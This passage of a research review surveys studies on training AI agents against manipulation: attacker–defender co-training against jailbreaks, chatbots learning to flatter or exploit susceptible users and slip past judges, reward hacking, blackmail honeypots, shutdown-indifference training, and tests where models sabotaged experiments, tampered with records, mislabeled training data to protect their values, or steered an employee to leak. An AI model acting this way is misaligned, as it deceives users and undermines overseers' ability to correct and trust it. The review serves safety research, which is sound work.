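Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. In their account, the fixed strategies keep both agents adaptable, each agent learns to exploit the other's adaptability, and these attempts at extortion push both towards cooperation. A separate test supports this explanation. Two agents that had already learned to extort became more cooperative when they trained against each other, although with one of the two training methods some pairs later went back to defecting.

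On this account, agents from the mixed pool remained susceptible to extortion, and their cooperation depended on that susceptibility. Two agents that can extort each other may reach a fair arrangement that neither would get from a manipulator that does not adapt. Freezing an agent from the mixed pool and training a new extorter against it would show how well it resists extortion. Weis and colleagues ran that test only on the agent trained solely against fixed strategies.

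Lee and colleagues added exploiters to their shaper's training. In each of six rounds, they froze the shaper's learning rule, trained an opponent to do as well as possible against it, and added that opponent to the training pool. In matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, this cut the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule's average score against other learning methods rose by 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.151 to 0.191. This is no clear sign of improvement, but scores against those methods don't measure resistance to exploiters.

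### An attacker and a defender that learn together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained the Amazon buyer, apply co-training to harmful requests. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a request, which is harmful in half the cases, and rewrites it to try to make a harmful request look innocent or an innocent one look suspicious. The defender then replies, and a separate model judges the exchange.

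The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones. The attacker receives the opposite reward, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. This gives the defender a reason not to refuse everything.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on requests not used in training. The middle column shows a version trained against a fixed set of attacks. Both trained versions were also trained on examples of ordinary helpful answers.

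| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Co-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Innocent but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

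Co-training did better than training against fixed attacks on three of the four attack tests and about equally well on the fourth. It also made the model slightly more likely to refuse innocent requests. WildJailbreak is not a fully independent test, because the undisguised requests used in training came from the same collection. Models trained against fixed attacks quickly learned to avoid almost all harmful answers during training, so their training results were a poor guide to how they would do on new attacks.

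Liu, Jiang and colleagues also ran three attack methods that adapt to the target model. Against the co-trained 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single request, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The defender was trained only on single exchanges, which may explain the smaller relative improvement, although X-Teaming's success rate against the 3-billion-parameter model fell further, from 88% to 62%. These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show how much of the protection would have come from training on fixed attacks.

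### Variety or simply more training?

Varied training often involves more training, and the studies differ in how well they separate the two. Singh compared agents with and without random opponents mixed in after 12,000 episodes each, so the mixed version had no extra practice. Without mixing, the last 4,000 episodes made the agent worse. The improvement therefore came from the random opponents, at least against the random player used in the test.

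LeRoy and Kolb trained each policy they tested for three million steps, with or without rotation. This fairly compares what a single policy learned, but rotation took nine million steps in total because each team member had three policies to train. The comparison does not show whether ordinary agents would have gained as much from an extra six million steps.

In Lee and colleagues' study, each of the six rounds with exploiters added 200 training steps, and the baseline was the rule before the first round. Some of the gain in matching pennies could therefore have come from the extra 1,200 steps rather than from the exploiters. Continuing for 1,200 steps with the original opponents would show how much.

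In the Self-RedTeam study, co-training produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the co-trained attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. But co-training used about 50% more training samples than training on fixed attacks, and took 44% to 48% longer.

The difference in time almost disappeared once both versions also practised on helpful answers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, co-training took 3 hours 32 minutes and training on fixed attacks took 3 hours 35 minutes. The table's figures come from versions trained this way, though on a different model, so longer training is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The model may also have become better at recognising attacks by learning to write them, since one network played both roles.

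Researchers could help separate these explanations by saving all the co-trained attacker's requests and training a second defender on them in random order, with as many samples as the first had. If the second defender resisted new attacks equally well, variety would be enough. If it did worse, the first defender must also have benefited from practising the attacker's role or from meeting attacks aimed at its weaknesses at the time.

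## Can reward training stop an agent from manipulating others?

Reward training can make an agent manipulate less if someone detects the manipulation and penalises it. But when the penalty depends on who the agent is talking to, training also rewards the agent for working out who will object. In experiments with chatbots, safeguards reduced the harm in some settings and made the manipulation subtler in others. No published experiment appears to show that agents trained this way continue to hold back once the penalty is removed.

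### When only some users object to flattery

An agent that refrains from manipulation can earn less reward, as the buyer that bluffed about its budget would have if it had told the truth. Suppose designers train a chatbot with two scripted users. Flattery earns −1 from the first, who appears in 98% of episodes, and +1 from the second, who appears in the other 2%. A candid reply earns 0 from both.

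| Policy | Reward from the 98% user | Reward from the 2% user | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always flatter | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Flatter only the user who likes it | 0 | +1 | +0.02 |

If the chatbot cannot tell the users apart, it has to treat them alike, and being candid earns the most reward. If it can tell them apart, it earns the most by flattering only the susceptible user. The average gain is tiny, but training may still produce this behaviour, because many methods compare several replies to the same message, and with the susceptible user a flattering reply always scores a full point more than a candid one.

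A larger penalty from the 98% user matters only if the chatbot has to guess which user it is talking to, because a chatbot that can identify its users never incurs the penalty. Suppose the phrase "I just need someone to agree with me" appears in 90% of the susceptible user's conversations and 1% of the other user's. Flattering whenever the phrase appears gains 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 per episode and loses 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so it still earns more than candour. If the penalty were 2 instead of 1, the loss would be 0.0196 and candour would earn more.

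To remove the incentive altogether, designers have to penalise flattery of the susceptible user too. That user won't complain, so designers need another way to detect the flattery. If an outside check catches one flattering reply in ten, the penalty has to be greater than 10 to outweigh the reward of 1.

### How chatbots learned to target 2% of users

In the study of simulated users mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers sampled 160 conversations and treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples. They then used an algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation to make the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely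 to write ones like those in the second.

They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for habits such as gambling, drinking or theft.
- In a booking service, the booking software always failed, but the user could not see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their views.

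At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The original model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and suggested how to avoid being noticed.

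Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user had a short profile, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same effect would be hard to notice in a real product, since a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with susceptible users.

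The chatbot could also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, perhaps because that description prompted extra care. When both kinds of user began with identical messages and profiles, the chatbot had to tell them apart from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Hiding obvious cues therefore made the targeting less accurate, but the chatbot now also manipulated some people who had not rewarded manipulation.

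These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but they do not measure how often it would with real people. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, and some settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that never worked.

### What safety training and filtering did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, using public collections of good and bad replies. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the safeguard made a harmful model look safer. Those tests were already a poor guide to harm, since a chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

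The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried guiding its judgements with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they treated the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples, which comes closest to penalising manipulation directly. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

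| Setting | What the chatbot learned without filtering | What happened with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage harmful habits | The judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones |
| Booking | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded | The chatbot stopped lying about success and began talking users out of booking |
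| Advice | To leave out risks, which made users more likely to act | The judge missed much of the subtle encouragement |
| Politics | To agree with extreme views | As in therapy, the judge removed most bad examples without removing the problem |

The booking result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to teach restraint, because the chatbot's manipulation got past a judge that could see the booking had failed and had been told that hiding an error was deception. Discouraging a user from travelling can look like ordinary advice, and it let the chatbot avoid the low rating it would have received for admitting the error. The judge was in effect another fixed opponent that the chatbot learned to get around.

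Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped much either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### Later experiments with susceptible users

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were susceptible. They mainly measured how much more a model exploited susceptible users than other users.

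Larger models exploited users less in therapy conversations, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited users more in the other two settings, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. The role given to the model explains part of this difference. When the experimenters told models in the advice setting that they were therapists, larger models no longer exploited users more. When the experimenters also stated which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style, the results came close to those from the therapy setting. Larger models seem to have responded better to explicit reasons for caution, but they also seem to have been better at detecting and exploiting a subtle wish for approval.

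Earlier safety training offered some protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7-billion-parameter chat models exploited them little or not at all. The training method may also have helped, because it compared five replies to the same message and so could not reinforce a harmful reply that the model never produced. In the earlier study, a rare harmful reply could enter training if its rating stood out among 160 conversations. Models could also earn reward honestly, since asking the user a question raised ratings in both the therapy and advice settings.

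This protection can fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no extra exploitation of susceptible users during the first half of its training, but by the end it showed more than two smaller models did. A designer who stopped checking halfway through would have concluded that the model was safe.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when the agent cannot easily tell who wants flattery. They trained a chatbot with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the posters whom readers had judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training raised that share by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage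 points of training users who sought validation, and did not raise it when no users did.

The chatbot had become more likely to approve of everyone, but it could still tell posters who were at fault from those who weren't. Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault, approval rose by 11 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who didn't.

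In the example with two scripted users, a chatbot that cannot tell them apart earns the most reward by being candid. Here the chatbot became more flattering, probably because the other users seldom penalised it for approving. When 24.6% of users seek validation, the usual share in this training method, flattering everyone increases the average reward as long as the penalty from other users is less than about a third of the reward from validation seekers.

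When Zhang and colleagues let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it learned to target users by goal. It approved of at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. It did not learn to target users when an arbitrary tag replaced the stated goal, unlike with the favourite colours in the earlier study. However, they tried this in only one training run, which was unusual in other ways.

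They also tried penalties, the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether punishing flattery teaches an agent to avoid it. In three training runs, they penalised the chatbot for approving of users whose hidden goal was to reflect on their behaviour. Approval fell in one run and rose in another. In the third, it fell in conversations like those used in training but rose by 9.5 points for Reddit posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Another penalty, which depended on whether the user was at fault, removed the unwanted approval in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. These results suggest a chatbot can learn to avoid a penalised reply in familiar conversations without becoming more candid elsewhere.

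Some models target vulnerable people without any special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models secret instructions to steer customers towards options the models would not normally recommend. For example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when it was given one, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

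Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. In the nine open models, the sales goal raised such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for otherwise identical customers who said it was not. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so not every capable model follows such instructions. The experiment does not show why it differed.

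Exploitative sales talk must be detected before it can be penalised, and Jiang and colleagues also measured how well detectors recognise it. Detectors trained for this task were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, whereas language models without that training averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not seen, so an agent trained against such a detector could learn to exploit the vulnerabilities the detector misses.

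### Does exploitation spread more easily than restraint?

An agent that learns to exploit its reward in one setting may also do so in others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic carried over to other topics within the same setting, and often to other settings. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in five "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that let a model raise its reward without doing the task properly or safely. Models learned to use the loopholes and carried their strategies to new tasks. Other models picked up the strategies when trained on data from these models. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that most games of this kind don't test harm that conflicts with a model's safety training, so a model may exploit a loophole without learning to mistreat people.

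The most direct comparison between the spread of exploitation and the spread of a safeguard is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They worked with a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, and trained a "Hacker" to find replies that it overrated. At the same time, an "Auditor" learned to recognise those replies from the reward model's internal activity. They then trained a new model with the reward

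adjusted reward = original reward × (Auditor's confidence that the reply is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 2, a reply that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps only 4%.

This worked well for sycophancy, which here meant giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Ordinary reward training raised one Llama model's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and the model scored almost as highly for helpfulness (78.6 compared with 79.2). The Auditor could reduce the reward for sycophancy with any user, whereas a penalty from users who object applies only with those users.

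Beigi and colleagues then trained the Hacker and the Auditor on one type of exploitation and tested them on others. In code gaming, a model passes programming tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its program. In length bias, it earns reward by writing longer replies. The table shows how much the Hacker's training raised the rate of each type of exploitation above the starting model's rate, and how much the Auditor lowered it from the rate under ordinary reward training. The percentages in brackets compare each change with the change from training on all three types at once.

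| Trained on | Tested on | Spread of exploitation | Spread of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 36.2% to 58.7% (69%) | 72.4% to 54.8% (53%) |
| Length bias | Sycophancy | 36.2% to 41.8% (17%) | 72.4% to 42.1% (91%) |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 4.2% to 28.3% (43%) | 61.3% to 48.2% (33%) |
| Length bias | Code gaming | 4.2% to 22.6% (33%) | 61.3% to 51.6% (24%) |

The Hacker that trained only on code became much more sycophantic, even though it was not rewarded for sycophancy. In three of the four comparisons, exploitation spread slightly further than the safeguard. In the fourth, the safeguard spread much further. Training on length bias hardly affected the Hacker's sycophancy, but the Auditor trained on length bias prevented nearly as much sycophancy as one trained on all three types. The Auditor may have transferred well because the reward model represents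 sycophancy and length bias in similar ways. The Auditor was much worse at recognising exploitation when either its training or the test involved code.

The two columns also measure different things. The Hacker itself had changed, and its new behaviour carried over to other tasks. The safeguard was a separate detector that adjusted the reward while another model trained. Its success shows that a detector can be useful beyond the exploits it was trained on, but it doesn't show that a model trained with it would stay honest when honesty reduced its reward.

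A model that learns to cheat does not always go on to worse conduct. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks and then cheated on some unfamiliar ones, but both still scored close to zero on almost all tests for sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users. They seemed to have learned a collection of coding tricks rather than a general drive to exploit, and they often failed to apply those tricks in less familiar tasks. The tasks were nearly all about software, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that earns its reward by influencing people.

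## Does refusal learned in staged temptations carry over to unlike situations?

A honeypot is a staged situation that gives a language model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. It serves the same purpose as a scripted adversary, although the temptation usually comes from the circumstances rather than from an opponent's offers. Training on refusals can make a model refuse in similar honeypots, but it seems to help little in unlike situations. Training on conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas has carried over better, and so has rewarding broad traits such as honesty. It is unclear whether models generalise better because they learn reasons or because the training examples are better in other ways.

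### Ten thousand refusals

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in three honeypots. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs.

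The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, such as one in which an AI assistant could sabotage a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that the assistant had refused. They then used these for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies instead of letting it try actions and earn reward. Despite this resemblance between the training scenarios and the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

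Next, they changed how the assistant refused. While generating the replies, they instructed the assistant to oppose deception, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training, so the model learned to reply this way without being told to. With the best version of the instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%. Roughly tripling the data brought it down to about 1%.

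Two of the published replies show the difference in how fully the assistants explain why they should refuse. In a plain refusal, an assistant that helps to repair fishing vessels spends most of its answer on how dangerous its rival is, then rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In a reply generated with the added instruction, an assistant refuses to change performance data, works through why doing so would be falsification, and plans to object through the proper channels.

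The honeypot training did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for misconduct in other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can remove the misconduct that would reveal a problem without removing much of the problem itself.

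The refusals also depended on the AI's name in the scenario, which should not matter. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called "Claude" than when it had another name. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Under another name, the model may fall back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

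### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The researchers then built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model, with no goal of its own at stake, only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the company's own staff should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

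This dataset contained only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the larger honeypot set. Training on it reduced misconduct on the honeypots just as much, and the resulting model did better on a wider assessment of misaligned behaviour.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Plain refusals of similar honeypots, 30 million tokens | 15% |
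| Refusals with ethical reasoning, 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the replies | 19% |

The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step to measure its effect. To make the advice set, Claude drafted and revised a question, then wrote a reply under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. In the final step, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to match it more closely.

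Without that rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original model's 22%, so talking about ethical dilemmas was not enough to produce the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the content of the replies, even though the first drafts had already come from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

### Reasons or better data?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. Their results could also be explained by the successful datasets being better or more varied in ways that have little to do with reasons.

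The number of examples does not explain the differences. The advice set was by far the smallest, and the results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. Differences in data quality are harder to rule out. The researchers also asked for openness and deference to humans in the instruction that produced more ethical reasoning, so that instruction may have changed what the assistant decided to do as well as how it justified the decision. The final rewrite could have improved the advice itself, or its tone and detail.

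Another of Anthropic's variants suggests that the setting of an example matters too. The researchers placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved replies, kept it there during training, and report that this reduced misconduct further. The model was practising good behaviour despite a contrary instruction, which is harder whatever reasons the reply gives.

Variety also helped without added reasons. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, where it had to act as an agent with tools.

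Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasons by keeping the scenarios, decisions and reply lengths fixed, and replacing the reasons with equally well-written ones that do not support the decision. If misconduct still fell to about 3%, sound reasons could not be the cause.

### Principles without examples

If a model can learn principles, it should apply them in cases it was never shown. Kutasov and colleagues tried training on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but a large set of such documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories still gave examples of AI systems acting well, along with the reasoning behind their actions.

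Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently tested this approach on open models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining means training a model on documents after it has learned general language but before it learns to act as an assistant. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about a charter that assigns work by rules such as giving priority to the crew with the fewest jobs that year. Others read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.

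The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. A model could have learned either rule from these examples. A bargaining script that always pairs pressure with a bad price has the same problem, because a model that refuses may have learned to reject the pressure or only the price. Here, reading documents about the charter led a model to follow it 90% of the time when the two rules later conflicted.

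The researchers overturned that preference by changing just 2% of the examples (164) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its principles may therefore reveal little about how it will act.

Rules that were not demonstrated in fine-tuning also carried over weakly. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that used five of the charter's seven clauses, leaving two that the models knew only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not read about the charter. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses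 with descriptions.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another Gemma model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on similar ambiguous cases without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

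Anthropic's more favourable result may come from the kind of reinforcement learning that followed. Its researchers used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reward and the documents encouraged the same behaviour. In the crew experiment, the reward favoured neither rule.

The crew experiment tests the effect of describing a principle better than it tests the effect of giving reasons for it. The charter is an arbitrary procedure, and understanding one clause does not help a model work out another, whereas an argument against blackmail may also apply to sabotage or fraud. The experiment shows that describing a principle is an unreliable way to make a model act on it, but it does not refute Anthropic's explanation.

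Written descriptions of values are also a poor guide to what will carry over. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely correlated with how much training on one affected the other (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). The similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values correlated more strongly, at 0.45. Two values that sound alike, such as resisting manipulation and refraining from it, may therefore have little effect on each other in training.

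### Rewarding broad traits

Most of Anthropic's dataset comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested reward directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained an OpenAI model on conversations in fields such as health, law and business, rewarding 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the comparison model received ordinary training data in their place.

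The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered deception, cheating on tasks and other problems. It improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 20 points on new conversations like those used in training. In a stricter test, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, for example, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, while the comparison model did so 14% of the time.

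To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. More varied conversations therefore cannot explain the gains by themselves. The reward for the traits favoured good decisions and may also have favoured replies with good reasons, so this experiment does not separate those two effects either.

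The model also became more cautious. It refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. Some of the extra refusals may have been appropriate, since many of the evaluations involve harmful requests. When the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

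The trained model also resisted some kinds of pressure better than the comparison model. When both were prompted to give bad medical guidance, the trained model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.12 and the comparison model's by 0.25. But the prompt was fixed, and nobody searched for one that would work better against the trained model.

### An agent that does not mind when it stops

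A narrower disposition is easier to reward precisely. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to train agents that will not go out of their way to avoid shutdown. An agent may resist shutdown because running longer would let it gain more (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Cullen and colleagues therefore reward agents for choosing at random between a shorter and a longer run, and for doing as well as possible in whichever they choose.

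The agents face the same task 32 times in a row and cannot tell the repetitions apart. An agent's reward for a run length shrinks each time it chooses that length again. As a simplified example, suppose a perfect result earns 1 the first time and 10% less with each repeat of the same length. An agent that always chooses the longer run earns 9.7 in total, while one that divides its choices equally between the two lengths earns 16.3. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it has to choose at random to get close to an equal division.

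The training worked in new tasks of the same kind. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, agents with ordinary rewards always chose the same run length in a given world. The trained agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness where 1 is an equal split. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the run length they had chosen. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to divide their choices almost equally in written tasks on subjects not seen in training.

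The researchers then gave the language models a different kind of choice, in which they could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score. In one example, the model has a 60% chance of stopping early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of stopping late with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change the odds to 30% and 70%, but this reduces the scores to 3 and 8.

leave the odds alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

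pay to change them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

A model that maximises its expected score will give up some score to change the odds of stopping early, but a model with no preference about how long it runs will not, because doing so lowers its score whether it stops early or late. Training reduced Qwen's average probability of making this trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which the trade was the more likely choice fell from more than half to at most 1%.

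Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a learned aversion that persists even when it lowers reward. The models had never practised this kind of choice, and not paying lowered their expected score. Nor had they only learned to choose at random, since they would then have paid half the time. An earlier version tested whether a smaller Llama model would try to influence a human overseer to let it run for longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% of cases to 47%.

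Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to change the shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score at every run length. A bargaining agent might similarly learn to refuse good offers. Qwen did not make this mistake. Both models chose between labelled options in short written questions, so the results do not show how they would behave as agents with real tools, or against someone trying to talk them into resisting shutdown.

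### What still went wrong in new settings

Anthropic says it has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested those models and others in new simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model in most scenarios. They searched for situations that produced failures, often by adjusting a scenario against particular models. The failure rates therefore do not show how often models would fail in ordinary use and are a poor basis for ranking them.

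In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment on another AI system, but its managers decide to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Five Claude models interfered in 39 of 100 runs instead of openly refusing and leaving the experiment alone, but they told the team each time.

In another scenario, a company founder asks the assistant to alter records that could show he had taken money from the company. The same five Claude models tampered with the records in 14 of 100 runs. Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Opus 4.6 did in eight of 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 did every time.

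The Claude models did worse when they had an ethical reason to be dishonest. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. Opus 4.8 answered incorrectly 74.4% of the time when told that transcripts labelled "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, but only 3.3% of the time when told that transcripts labelled "yes" would be used that way.

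Some models wrote in their reasoning that a truthful label would train away behaviour they considered right, which supports the explanation that they gave wrong labels to protect that behaviour. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the number of wrong labels, and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly 92.2% of the time. Letting the models decline to answer under the original definition also helped, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong answer in 16.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. Models from other companies made fewer errors, though Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

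In a single run, Opus 4.5 came closer to manipulating a person. Acting as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, the model believed the company had published a misleading safety claim. After managers rejected its concerns and the system blocked its emails to outsiders, it turned to a frightened junior employee. It gave her evidence, explained how she could get the information out, and drafted an innocent-looking question for her to post to outside researchers. It also warned her of the risks and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. Lynch and colleagues interpret its private reasoning as moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation, but they still consider its conduct a failure.

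These cases point to a possible weakness in teaching models to reason about ethics. A model that refuses blackmail because it would be wrong may decide that deceiving its overseers is right when it thinks they are doing harm. An aversion to manipulation would be of limited use if the model dropped it whenever the cause seemed good enough. The follow-up does not show that Anthropic's training caused this behaviour, because it did not test the same models without that training.

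### Did the models know it was a test?

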